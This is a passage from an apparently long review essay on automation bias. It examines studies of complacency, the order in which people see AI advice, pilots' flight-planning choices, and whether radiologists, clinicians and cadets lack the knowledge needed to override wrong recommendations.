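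However, the complacency scores also correlated with proneness to boredom (r = 0.596) and with everyday lapses of attention, such as failing to notice road signs (r = 0.709), according to *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019). The second correlation means that the scores for complacency and lapses of attention shared about half of their variance. The high scorers may simply have been students whose minds wandered, especially when the automation did nothing unexpected.

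The high scorers' steering supports this interpretation. Their average tracking error was almost twice as large as the others' (30.15 compared with 15.98), and they rated the work as more demanding. If they had trusted the automation and turned their attention to the manual tasks, they should have steered at least as well as the others. Prinzel suggests that people who have trouble dividing their attention may start trusting the automation as a way to cope. In that case, trust would result from their difficulties with the work and wouldn't need to come from a first impression.

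Merritt and colleagues tried to develop a better scale in 2019, partly because the old one mentioned outdated technology such as video recorders. They tested 12 of the original 16 statements on 475 people online and found that the answers fitted neither the four factors Singh and colleagues had proposed nor a single factor. They also wrote ten new statements, which formed two separate scales, one about using automation to reduce workload and the other about whether automation needs monitoring when people are busy.

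Only the monitoring scale predicted how often people said they would check automation in imagined situations, such as riding in a self-driving car. This is not very surprising, because people were answering similar questions twice. The monitoring scale was almost unrelated to the old complacency scale (a correlation of about 0.05), so a person could be "complacent" on one and not on the other. Neither scale measures whether people ever had a reason to examine their views. Even a perfect measure of how willing someone is to monitor automation would not show whether Langer's theory explains that willingness.

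### Seeing strengths or failures first

Experiments with AI have tested first impressions more directly by varying the order in which people see a system's successes and failures. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, showed people 40 pictures of insects and other arthropods, each with a label that supposedly came from an AI. Nineteen labels were correct and 21 were wrong. Some participants saw all the correct labels first, and others saw all the wrong ones first. They rated their trust in the system after every five pictures. The analysis covered 111 people, about half of whom had taken at least a year of university entomology courses.

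The novices trusted the system about equally in either order and overestimated its accuracy. They probably couldn't recognise many of its errors, so their lack of knowledge can explain their trust.

Seeing the correct labels first led people with training to report much higher trust on average, but this difference alone doesn't show that first impressions biased them. Suppose a person's trust always matched the share of labels that had been correct so far. Their average trust over the eight ratings would be 80% if the correct labels came first and 17% if the wrong ones did. Either way, their final rating would be 47.5%, with every picture weighed equally.

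Among the trained participants, trust ratings fell considerably when the errors came last but rose only slightly when the errors came first, although the two changes should have been about the same size. At the end, those who had seen the correct labels first also gave a higher estimate of the system's accuracy, even though everyone had seen the same 40 labels. One participant in the errors-first group noticed that the system had improved but still distrusted it because its earlier mistakes "were too scandalous".

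Early distrust persisted, which is some evidence that a first impression can last. But distrust would tend to make people override a system too often. Early trust, which could lead people to follow wrong advice, did not last, and 21 of the 28 trained participants who saw the correct labels first said their trust had later declined. The participants also rated the labels without having to act on them, so the experiment didn't measure commission errors.

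A later experiment by some of the same researchers did find that a good first impression led to more mistakes. In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2021), people checked whether kitchen staff in cooking videos were following certain rules, with an AI tool that helped them search the videos for actions and objects. Everyone checked the same rules, but some began with rules that brought out the tool's strengths and others with rules that exposed its weaknesses. People who saw the strengths first made significantly more errors than those who saw the weaknesses first because they relied too much on the tool, although they also had a more accurate picture of what it could do well. Those who saw the weaknesses first underestimated the tool and relied more on themselves. *On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions* (Nourani,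 Roy and colleagues, 2022) is a longer article that includes the same experiment, so it doesn't count as a replication.

This is better evidence that an early impression can cause overreliance, but it doesn't show that people ignored what they saw later. Participants chose their own searches and which videos to watch. Someone who has just seen the tool succeed has a good reason to accept its next answer without watching the video, and will then miss some of its mistakes. So the two groups may have seen different evidence, even though they worked through the same rules. People could learn sensibly from everything they see and still keep a false impression, because the impression affects how much they check.

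The timing of errors may also matter. Nourani and colleagues cite work by Kim and others in which early errors reduced people's reliance on a system, while later errors reduced it only temporarily. Reliance might recover because people return to their first impression, or because the system starts giving good advice again and by then has a longer record of success.

### Separating commitment from learning

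An experimenter could separate commitment from ordinary learning by keeping the evidence the same and changing only people's reasons for thinking about it, as Chanowitz and Langer did. For example, two groups could watch the same recording of an aid making some mistakes. The experimenter would tell one group that they will later supervise the aid, and the other that the recording is background to a different task. Both groups would then supervise the aid. If the second group followed more wrong advice, Langer's theory could explain it, but the experimenter would first have to check that both groups had noticed and remembered the mistakes. People who hadn't would have less evidence to reconsider.

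It would also help to show everyone the same evidence later on. In the kitchen experiment, everyone would see the relevant video after each answer, whether or not they had asked for it. If the group that saw the tool's strengths first still followed its wrong answers more often at the end, that would be a lasting order effect that a difference in evidence couldn't explain, although people might also have remembered the earliest answers best.

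Another test would be to ask people to reconsider the system without telling them anything new. Midway through, half of the participants would write down what the system had got right and wrong so far and how much they would now rely on it. This should make little difference to people who have been updating their views all along. If people are holding on to an impression they never examined, they should start to override more of the wrong advice, but not more of the correct advice. Overriding more of both could mean only that the question had made them suspicious.

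## Can an early recommendation steer a decision the operator goes on to examine?

An operator with no fixed opinion of a system may still settle too early on its answer in a particular case. If so, checking the evidence is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because the operator checks with an answer already in mind. The most detailed evidence comes from airline pilots who looked at the weather and compared several routes but sometimes still chose a bad one that a computer had suggested.

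### Thirty pilots and a flight-planning tool

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) asked 30 airline pilots to replan flights around bad weather. The pilots averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. They all worked through the same four cases in the same order, thinking aloud.

The experimenters randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions of a planning tool. In the sketching version, pilots drew a route by clicking navigation points in sequence, and the computer worked out the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes. In another version, they could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within those limits. The automatic version had all these functions and also displayed, at the start of each case, a suggested route chosen to avoid all forecast turbulence and rain.

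In Case 1, thunderstorms blocked a flight from Portland to Northbrook, near Chicago. All 30 pilots went north of the storm. Of the 20 who could get suggestions from the computer, 18 took its exact route, which passed close to the forecast storm as it turned towards the destination. Of the other ten, who sketched their own routes, only two chose that route and six stayed further north.

Part of this difference is unsurprising, since there were many reasonable ways around the storm and pilots drawing their own routes were bound to choose different ones. The think-aloud records help explain why they also kept further from the storm. To draw a northern route, a pilot had to decide where to go after a navigation point called DPR. He zoomed in on the map and saw that one of the next legs passed close to the forecast storm, which led him to consider what would happen if the forecast was wrong. One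 sketching pilot said, "Let's take a look at how much further north we could go." Most pilots who were given suggestions saw a finished route on a national map and thought it looked fine.

Layton and colleagues hadn't predicted this result. They had expected automatic suggestions to make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts, but hadn't noticed that this mattered in Case 1. They admit that, as designers, they had overlooked the same thing as the pilots who used the automatic version.

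Nobody made a commission error in Case 1, because the computer's route was reasonable. In Case 2, the suggestions helped. Of the 20 pilots who received them, 19 chose to go north of a storm. Four of the ten sketching pilots chose to go south, where headwinds lengthened the flight by about eight minutes and increased fuel use by about 3%. Three of the sketching pilots had not looked at the wind map.

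### A bad route that pilots had compared with others

Case 3 tested how pilots would respond to a poor suggestion. Thunderstorms were scattered across the route from Cheyenne to San Antonio, and the computer treated the forecast as certain. Its automatic suggestion was an eastern route between two severe storms that could grow and merge. A western route was better. One of the ten sketching pilots chose the eastern route, as did three of the ten who could ask for suggestions and four of the ten who received one automatically.

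Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group worked out detailed routes in more than one direction, compared with five in the sketching group and three in the group that could ask for suggestions. All ten in the automatic group also looked at the weather radar. A simple failure to check is therefore a poor explanation for their choices.

One pilot in the automatic group, whom Layton and colleagues call A9, compared the suggested route with the original flight plan before looking at any weather information. He then compared the weather on the two routes and sketched a western route. The forecast for that route showed moderate turbulence up to 29,000 feet over the last third of the flight, so he rejected it and took the computer's eastern route. In his debriefing, he said he would prefer the western route.

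Another pilot, C8, asked the computer for a route and got the same eastern suggestion. He also sketched a western route and found moderate turbulence on it, but he raised the altitude of one leg to avoid the turbulence and eventually chose that route. A9 might have been able to do something similar, since his aircraft could fly at 33,000 feet. Instead, he rejected the western route because of a single fault and returned to the computer's suggestion. Several pilots who did this showed no sign of having considered how uncertain the weather around the eastern route was.

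A9's later preference suggests that he knew enough to recognise the better route, which is evidence against a lack of knowledge. But it isn't conclusive, because he may have worked out the answer only when the experimenters asked him to reflect on it.

The recommendation also can't be the whole explanation. A sketching pilot, S6, chose the eastern route without any suggestion. At each navigation point, he picked the next leg by avoiding the nearest storm, and he never compared the complete eastern and western routes. Like A9, he said at the debriefing that the western route was clearly better. So pilots could reject a good route on narrow grounds even when no computer had recommended another. When there is a suggestion, it gives them a ready-made alternative to the route they rejected.

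This is why Layton and colleagues called "overreliance" a "shallow" label. It describes the outcome but doesn't help a designer decide what to change. In their explanation, a pilot who is given a finished route doesn't have to build one leg by leg, so he may never look closely at the place where the storm could cause trouble. One remedy they suggest is for the computer to show the best route on each side of a storm, which would give the pilot a reason to compare them.

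The numbers in Case 3 are too small to establish that automatic suggestions caused more bad choices. If the version of the tool had made no difference, a gap at least as large as one pilot in ten against four in ten would still arise about 30% of the time (Fisher's exact test, two-sided). Combining the two groups that could get suggestions gives seven out of 20 against one out of ten, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 21% of the time. Smith, McCoy and colleagues write in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a NASA report on the same experiment, that one design "caused four times as many pilots" to accept a poor route, which is strong wording for a difference of three pilots.

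Case 4 is also inconclusive. On a flight from Albuquerque to New Orleans, seven pilots in the automatic group took the northern route the computer suggested, compared with five in each of the other groups. This difference could easily be due to chance, and the northern route was not a mistake. It saved a little time and fuel, while the southern route gave more protection if the storm moved.

Layton, McCoy and colleagues (1993), in a NASA report also titled *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, describe an identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who help to plan flights from the ground. Smith et al. (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, considered dispatchers and pilots together. They concluded that a suggestion made early in a person's own evaluation of a problem can affect how they assess the situation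 and judge the alternatives, and that a poor suggestion can strongly influence them to make a poor decision. Including the dispatchers makes this conclusion less dependent on a few pilots, but both groups worked on the same cases, so it may still depend on the particular storms in those cases.

The experiment also did not compare an early suggestion with a late one. The sketching pilots received no suggestion, and nobody planned a complete route and then saw the computer's. The experiment therefore shows how a suggestion can change the way people plan, but not whether a later suggestion would have done less harm.

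### How an early answer could affect later evidence

One way an early recommendation could steer a later decision is through anchoring, in which people's estimates stay too close to a number they have already seen. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports an experiment in which people saw an anchor either before or after background information and then made an estimate. The anchor had more influence when it came first. In that case, estimates were on average 51% as far from the anchor as the true value was, compared with 68% when the anchor came after the background information.

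Moving towards a good adviser's estimate is sensible, so a final answer close to the advice isn't necessarily a sign of bias. Bias is more likely if the same advice has a larger effect simply because it came first.

An early answer could also bias how people interpret later evidence, in favour of the option already ahead. Suppose a doctor considers two diagnoses, A and B, equally likely. One test result is three times as likely if A is correct, and another is three times as likely if B is correct, so they should cancel out in either order. But suppose the doctor treats any result against the current favourite as only half as strong, counting it as 1.5 to one instead of three to one. After reading both results, the doctor will think A is twice as likely as B if the result for A came first (3 / 1.5), and B twice as likely as A if the result for B came first.

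A machine's recommendation could create the initial favourite in the same way. Distortion might explain why A9 treated turbulence as a decisive objection to the western route but did not look as hard for problems with the eastern one. The misremembered gas readings in Manzey's life-support experiment could be another example.

Doctors use the term premature closure for accepting a diagnosis that seems to fit before properly considering the alternatives. To an observer, this can look the same as a checking failure caused by automation bias, since important evidence goes unread in both cases. But a doctor can settle just as prematurely on their own first idea as on a computer's, so premature closure need not involve any special regard for automation. A9 did consider an alternative but stopped once he found a fault with it, whereas C8 went on to sketch and compare two western routes.

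Calling the pilots' behavior "premature cognitive commitment" extends Langer's term, which describes people who accept a claim because it seems irrelevant to them. The pilots knew that the suggested route mattered, and most of them examined it. Langer's experiments aren't evidence that pilots anchor on a suggested route, and the flight-planning study doesn't test her explanation of how beliefs become fixed.

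### Judging before or after seeing the advice

If seeing the advice first biases how people read the evidence, they should follow wrong advice less often when they have to judge the case themselves before seeing it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with photographs of meals. Participants had to choose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrates. A simulated AI correctly identified the ingredient to remove in 75% of cases.

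Participants saw the AI's suggestion immediately in some versions, while in others they had to decide first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see it. When the AI was wrong, participants who saw its suggestion immediately chose to remove the ingredient it named 64% of the time, compared with 48% in the three slower versions combined. On the complete decision, which included the replacement, they followed the wrong suggestion 30% of the time when they saw it immediately and 26% in the slower versions, a difference that was not statistically significant.

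The experiment found no significant difference between deciding first and waiting, or between deciding first and clicking. The benefit may therefore come from anything that slows people down or makes them more active, rather than specifically from forming a judgement before seeing the advice.

When the AI was wrong, participants also did worse with the slower versions than with no AI. Without an AI, they found the right ingredient in 49% of the meals that the AI got wrong, compared with 27% in the slower versions and 8% when the suggestion appeared immediately. Many participants would have missed the ingredient anyway, but lack of knowledge can't explain why the advice made them do so much worse.

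Experts showed a smaller effect. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists were asked to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's assessment together with the image. The other eight had to record a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's assessment, and could then change their answers. The final diagnoses agreed with the AI on 91% of findings in the first group and 89% in the second. Most findings were absent from most images, so agreement was likely to be high in either group.

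The difference was clearer for findings that the AI flagged as present, which radiologists reported 71% of the time when they saw the AI's assessment immediately and 65% when they judged first. A red triangle appeared next to a finding once the AI's confidence reached 60%. Radiologists who saw the AI's assessment immediately reported 20% of the findings just below this threshold (55% to 59% confidence) and 48% of those just above it (60% to 65%). Those who judged first reported 25% and 40%, respectively. The AI's confidence differed little between the two sets of findings, so the triangle itself probably affected what radiologists reported, especially when they saw it from the start.

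This influence was both helpful and harmful. Fogliato and colleagues separately analysed the findings on which they expected radiologists to disagree least. When the AI was right about these, radiologists who saw its assessment immediately were correct 96% of the time, compared with 94% for those who judged first. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 62% and 66%. This four-point difference is no larger than the uncertainty in the estimates, so it is only weak evidence that judging first prevents commission errors.

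The order also seemed to matter less when the stakes were higher. For flagged findings that would require immediate care, radiologists reported 67% when they saw the AI's assessment immediately and 65% when they judged first. For less critical findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. Perhaps they examined the critical findings more carefully in either case. However, Fogliato and colleagues chose this comparison after seeing the results, so a new experiment is needed to confirm the pattern.

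Two other studies, both cited by Fogliato and colleagues, found little or no effect of order. In an earlier study by Fogliato and others, asking people for a prediction before showing them the computer's made no detectable difference to anchoring or performance. A 2019 study by Green and Chen found only marginal gains in performance.

More recent studies are mixed too. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a 2025 randomised trial with 70 clinicians, diagnostic accuracy was 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when the clinician did, which was not a significant difference. Clinicians using traditional resources scored 75%, and the AI alone scored 90%. These averages can't show whether clinicians followed more wrong advice when the AI's opinion came first, because the benefit of following an AI that is usually right could hide the harm done when it is wrong. The system also combined both opinions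 into a summary that pointed out where they disagreed, which may have prompted clinicians to reconsider whichever opinion came first.

In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025), eight professionals marked brief disruptions of sleep in overnight recordings, with AI help either from the start or as a check on their completed work. Their counts of the disruptions were more accurate with the later check, but timing had no overall effect on how well they identified individual ones. Most preferred AI help from the start, which was also faster. With only eight people, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

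In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), 552 US adults practised checking health claims. Some saw an AI's answer first, and others began with the evidence. About eight days later, 474 participants judged new claims without an AI. The evidence-first group did no better than the answer-first group, and may have done slightly worse (odds ratio 0.79, p = 0.052). However, the AI's answers during practice were always correct, so the experiment measured learning, not whether people would follow wrong advice. Besides order, the groups also differed in whether participants committed to an answer, revised it and received feedback.

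Order had a stronger effect when people were forming opinions about products. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people AI summaries and customer reviews of four products, such as a camera and a dog leash. Participants rated each product on a five-point scale before and after each piece of information. AI summaries moved ratings about 0.89 points in their direction when they came first, but only about 0.39 points when they came after the reviews. Order did not change the influence of the reviews to a comparable degree.

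A summary might reasonably have less effect on someone who has already read the reviews, because less of it is new to them. These ratings also had no right or wrong answers. When the reviews contradicted an earlier AI summary, people moved strongly towards the reviews, so the initial impression didn't stop them from responding to contrary evidence when the experiment put it directly in front of them. But on a shopping site, someone who likes the summary may never scroll down to the reviews.

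Participants were also poor judges of the summaries' influence. In about 28% of cases, they ranked the reviews as more helpful even though the AI summary had changed their rating more. Operators' own reports are therefore unlikely to settle whether a recommendation influenced them.

### Holding on to one's own first answer

People who judge first may be less likely to anchor on the machine's answer, but they then have their own answer to defend. The radiologists who recorded provisional diagnoses changed only 70 of 10,560 after seeing the AI's assessment. They revised about 5% of the diagnoses that disagreed with it.

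The published averages allow a rough estimate of how often the radiologists who judged first should have accepted the AI's answer when they disagreed with it. Judged against the majority opinion of other radiologists, the AI was right on 94% of findings and these radiologists were right on 90%. Their final answers differed from the AI's on 11% of findings. Each finding was either present or absent, so in every disagreement either the AI or the radiologist was right. For the AI to be right four percentage points more often overall, it must have been right on about 7.5 of those 11 points and the radiologists on about 3.5, which means the AI was right in about two-thirds of the disagreements.

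The radiologists may have had good reasons for some of their disagreements with the AI. But they often spent little time on its assessments, and found them useful for only 17% of images, compared with 36% for the radiologists who saw them immediately. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reopening a finished diagnosis takes effort, much like returning to a task after an interruption. They also cite research in which people who reversed a decision felt more regret, even when the reversal had improved the outcome.

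People may stick to their first answer most when they feel sure of it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) includes an exploratory analysis of 206 trials in which 27 participants had initially disagreed with an AI. They switched to its answer 81.8% of the time when their confidence was lowest and 35.9% when it was highest. This relationship remained after accounting for whether the person and the AI were correct. Relying on confidence is sensible if people tend to be right when they feel sure, but it does not protect them from mistakes they feel sure about.

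Numerical forecasts are another way to measure how far people move from their own view. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 participants made a forecast, saw advice and then revised their forecast. On average, they moved 38% of the way towards advice from an "enterprise" AI, 41% towards a personal AI and 44% towards a human expert. If the adviser is as accurate as the participant and their errors are independent, the best forecast is the average of the two. By that standard, people gave their own forecasts slightly too much weight. But a different analysis of the same rounds put the weight on advice at 55% to 65%, which would mean they gave their own forecasts too little, so the direction of the error depends on the analysis. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists gave their own estimates only slightly more weight than the AI's.

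Commitment to one's own answer also makes the order experiments harder to interpret. People who judge first might follow wrong advice less often because they have evaluated the evidence without bias, or because they are reluctant to change an answer they have recorded. If the reason is reluctance, they should also reject more good advice, as the radiologists seem to have done. A fairer test would have people study the evidence before seeing the advice but not record an answer. The 30-second wait in the meal experiment came close to this, and it worked about as well as making people decide first. But participants may not have spent the 30 seconds thinking about the meal.

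## When does the operator simply not know enough to override?

Giving people more time, or showing them the evidence first, can help only those who would recognise the error if they looked for it. Others lack the knowledge needed to recognise it, which can be of four kinds.

### Four things a person may lack

A person with too little domain knowledge can see the evidence and not understand it. On a brain scan, an infundibulum, a harmless widening where a small artery branches off, can look like an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in the artery wall. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) showed radiologists some scans on which AI software had made this mistake. A trainee who has never learned the difference has no grounds for rejecting the software's finding. If she lacks this knowledge, she still can't say what the structure is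 when a colleague points to it and no software is involved.

An expert who lacks information about the case may be as unable as a novice to override wrong advice. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked people to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. In the hardest rounds, one of these features was completely hidden, so nobody could check an adviser's answer by eye. When missing case information causes a mistake, experts and novices both make it, and they correct it once they learn the missing fact. But an operator who could have found the fact with one click and didn't has failed to check.

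It is harder for operators to learn when the system fails. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) describes a sepsis prediction model that hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time. They may have noticed the false alarms, but the misses would have been harder to spot because there was no alert to question. To test for this lack of knowledge, researchers can ask users how often the system is right and compare their answers with its record, or check whether users follow it as readily on the cases it handles badly.

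Finally, a person may know enough to judge the case but misjudge their own competence. A doctor who underestimates her skill may give up a correct diagnosis because she assumes the software is more accurate, while an overconfident colleague may reject good advice. This problem shows up as a gap between how well people think they perform and how well they do on a test.

### Misjudging the better option, or knowingly choosing the worse one

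Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, classified bad decisions about automation by where they go wrong. In a recognition error, the operator doesn't realise there is a choice between relying on the automation and doing the task another way. In an appraisal error, the operator knows about both options but misjudges how well they would turn out. In an action error, the operator knowingly picks the option with the worse expected outcome. Any of these errors can lead people to use automation too much or too little.

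A doctor might leave out a safe medicine because of a false alert. If she doesn't know the software allows her to dismiss alerts, she makes a recognition error. If she thinks such alerts are nearly always right, when they are often wrong, she makes an appraisal error. If she is confident the medicine is safe but leaves it out because dismissing the alert requires filling in a form, she makes an action error.

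Better knowledge could prevent the first two errors but not the third. An appraisal error, though, can have causes other than ordinary ignorance. The doctor may overrate the alerts because nobody told her how often they are wrong, because she accepted a colleague's praise of them years ago and never reconsidered it, or because she believes that computers are generally more reliable than people. Classifying the error helps to locate the mistake, but someone still has to find out why she overrated the alerts.

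Action errors seem rare in the laboratory, since only one student in Manzey's life-support experiments knowingly went against the readings. Such errors are also hard to identify, because the better option depends on whose outcomes count. Two radiologists in the study by Kim and colleagues said they would feel compelled to order further tests on an AI finding they doubted, because of the possible legal consequences. These tests may be worse for the patient but better for a radiologist who fears being sued.

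### Novices and experts given the same wrong advice

Novices usually make more commission errors than experts. Lack of knowledge could explain this, but so could greater trust in the system among novices.

Suppose an aid gives wrong advice on a set of cases. Experts can judge 90% of these cases correctly and novices only 50%, and everyone follows the advice when they can't judge for themselves. Experts then make errors in 10% of cases and novices in 50%, although both groups trust the aid equally. Now suppose instead that novices can also judge 90% of the cases correctly, but trust the aid so much that they abandon four out of every nine correct judgements. They again make errors in 50% of cases. Testing the novices without the advice would show whether they lack knowledge or trust the aid too much, since in the second case they would do as well alone as the experts.

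The best-known medical comparison lacks such a test. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to BI-RADS categories, a standard scale for breast imaging findings. Each mammogram came with a category that an AI had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists chose the wrong category 80% of the time, moderately experienced ones 75% and very experienced ones 55%. When the suggestion was correct, all three groups chose the wrong category 18% to 20% of the time.

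The very experienced group had only five members, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). More importantly, the researchers acknowledged that they had not compared these results with radiologists' performance without AI, the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging reports. If the two sets of mammograms were equally hard, and correct suggestions raised accuracy while wrong ones lowered it, the very experienced readers' unaided accuracy was between 45% and 82%. The wrong suggestions could therefore have lowered their accuracy by anything from almost nothing to 37 percentage points.

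So the experts' errors don't prove that they were biased. Some of them may have found these mammograms difficult even without the AI. They may also have known a lot about mammograms but very little about the AI, partly because it got the first ten cases right. After seeing that, someone who started with no idea of its reliability could reasonably expect it to be right about 92% of the time (11/12, by Laplace's rule of succession), but it was right in 70% of the remaining cases.

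In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten professional readers from the UK's National Health Service examined 60 breast screening cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers found a median of 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The additional misses with the prompts are omission errors, and a lack of domain knowledge can't explain them because the readers could find many of the same cancers without help. They may still not have known how often the AI missed a cancer.

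The aneurysm study also has a baseline, and its results differ sharply by experience. Kim and colleagues had nine radiologists read 20 scans twice, once with the AI and once without, at least four weeks apart. Three were trainees with a year or less of experience in neuroradiology, three were qualified radiologists and three were qualified neuroradiologists. The AI had marked a false finding on half of the scans. The table shows how often each group was certain that there was no aneurysm where the AI had wrongly marked one.

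| Experience | Certain it was clear, without AI | Certain it was clear, with AI | Real aneurysms found without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainees | 63% | 23% | 69% |
| Qualified radiologists | 60% | 47% | 97% |
| Qualified neuroradiologists | 63% | 63% | 94% |

Without the AI, the trainees dismissed these places as often as the neuroradiologists did, but they may still have known less. A trainee may call an artery clear because nothing about it caught her attention, whereas a neuroradiologist may have noticed a loop in the vessel and recognised it as harmless. This difference affects their answers only when the AI marks the loop and the trainee has to decide what it is. If she accepts the mark, it may be because she doesn't know enough to reject it, not because she is deferring to the software.

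The last column supports this interpretation. The trainees missed almost a third of the real aneurysms on their own but found all of them with the AI, so they had good reason to take its findings seriously, though this doesn't settle how seriously. But their caution also led them to recommend a follow-up MRI for 21 of the 30 false findings, compared with nine when they read the same scans without the AI.

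A better baseline for the trainees would be a plain arrow pointing to the same place, with no suggestion of what might be there. If they suspected an aneurysm as often with the arrow as with the AI's mark, the problem would be that they couldn't interpret what they saw. If they suspected one mainly when the AI had marked it, their trust in the AI would be the better explanation. The experiment would also need more readers, since each group had only three.

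Trust in an automated adviser need not be specific to machines. In another experiment in Sánchez's review, experimenters gave physicians the same incorrect advice but attributed it to either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced the physicians' accuracy to a similar extent in both cases. One would expect this if they couldn't see the error, but also if they deferred to anyone who seemed authoritative.

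### Knowing about AI and knowing about aircraft

Even someone who can't judge a case may know enough about AI to treat its advice with caution. Horowitz and Kahn tested whether such knowledge affects reliance by giving their aircraft task to about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with a time limit of seven or ten seconds. In most of the timed rounds, they answered, received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst, and could then change their answer. The experimenters chose at random whether the advice was right or wrong.

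People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. They suggest that complete novices are wary of AI, people with a little knowledge trust it too much, and knowledgeable people rely on it more appropriately.

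The decline at the top is less certain than the curve suggests, because only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly. And changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake when the advice is right half of the time. The results for people who had done badly in the practice rounds are more informative. When the AI's advice led them to change their answer, the change was for the better only about half of the time if they had little background in AI, but nearly 70% of the time if they had a lot. So people who knew more about AI seem to have been better at telling right advice from wrong (sensitivity), although they may also have been better at the task in ways that five practice rounds couldn't detect.

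Most participants could hardly do the task. They got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right (53%), when guessing would give 50%, even though these rounds had no time limit and no hidden features. Participants who were guessing had no evidence with which to contradict the adviser.

This matters for a later comparison with future army officers. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Their error analysis covered only the easier rounds, in which people could check the answer by eye.

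Cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials (20 of 516) and members of the public in 9.0% (143 of 1,592). These totals appear to include trials in which the AI was right. The AI was wrong in about half the trials, and in those the rates were roughly 8% for cadets and 18% for the public. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias. They suggest that military education and experience with AI may explain the difference, but say they can't prove it.

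But the cadets were also much better at identifying aircraft. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public, and this difference alone could account for the result. Suppose that people either recognise an aircraft or guess, and that half of all guesses are right. Lucky guesses would then be as common as wrong answers, making up 23% of the cadets' answers and 48% of the public's. If people never abandoned an answer they knew, the cadets must have abandoned about a third of their lucky guesses after wrong advice (8/23) and the public slightly more (18/48), so the two groups would have treated the advice almost identically.

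The calculation is rough, since the practice rounds were easier than the real ones and the cadets made only 20 of these errors. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for each person's practice score in a statistical model, and the cadets still made fewer errors, but a score out of five is a very noisy measure of skill. If every member of the public had guessed, the standard deviation of their scores would have been about 22 percentage points, and it was actually 25. Because these scores mostly reflected luck, adjusting for them could not remove the difference in skill between the groups. People's background in AI did not predict errors in this model, so the model offers no direct support for the idea that learning about AI protected the cadets.

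Another result is harder to attribute to skill with aircraft. Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested, and 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. The matched public responded almost equally to both descriptions. The cadets may have paid more attention to how trustworthy the adviser was.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which they interpret as a sign of aversion to algorithms. That figure must include many trials in which participants already agreed with the advice and had nothing to change. If the cadets were as accurate as they were in practice, correct advice would have contradicted them in only about one trial in nine.

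### Participants without knowledge or stakes

Other studies, like the aircraft one, have asked people to do tasks they know little about. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) reviewed research on AI systems that explain their recommendations. They counted nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine recruited workers from Amazon's crowdsourcing site for tasks in which they had no stake or relevant knowledge, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Two others recruited people with expertise, including medical students, but gave them tasks unlike their real work.

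Three studies that tested experts on realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of bias, and all four studies that found no bias also used experts on tasks that suited them. (The groups of studies that found evidence of bias add up to ten, not nine, so the counts are approximate.) Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the reported automation bias may come from participants who had no incentive to review the advice properly, since crowd workers earn more by finishing quickly.

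A lack of knowledge would explain the pattern just as well. Crowd workers differ from doctors both in what they know and in what they stand to lose, and the survey can't separate the two. A worker who could judge the case might follow the computer's prediction without bothering to check it, but one who has no idea whether a stranger will reoffend might follow it even after thinking hard, and this could be the best strategy available. Most of the studies that found bias also involved predictions about the future, which are difficult for experts too.

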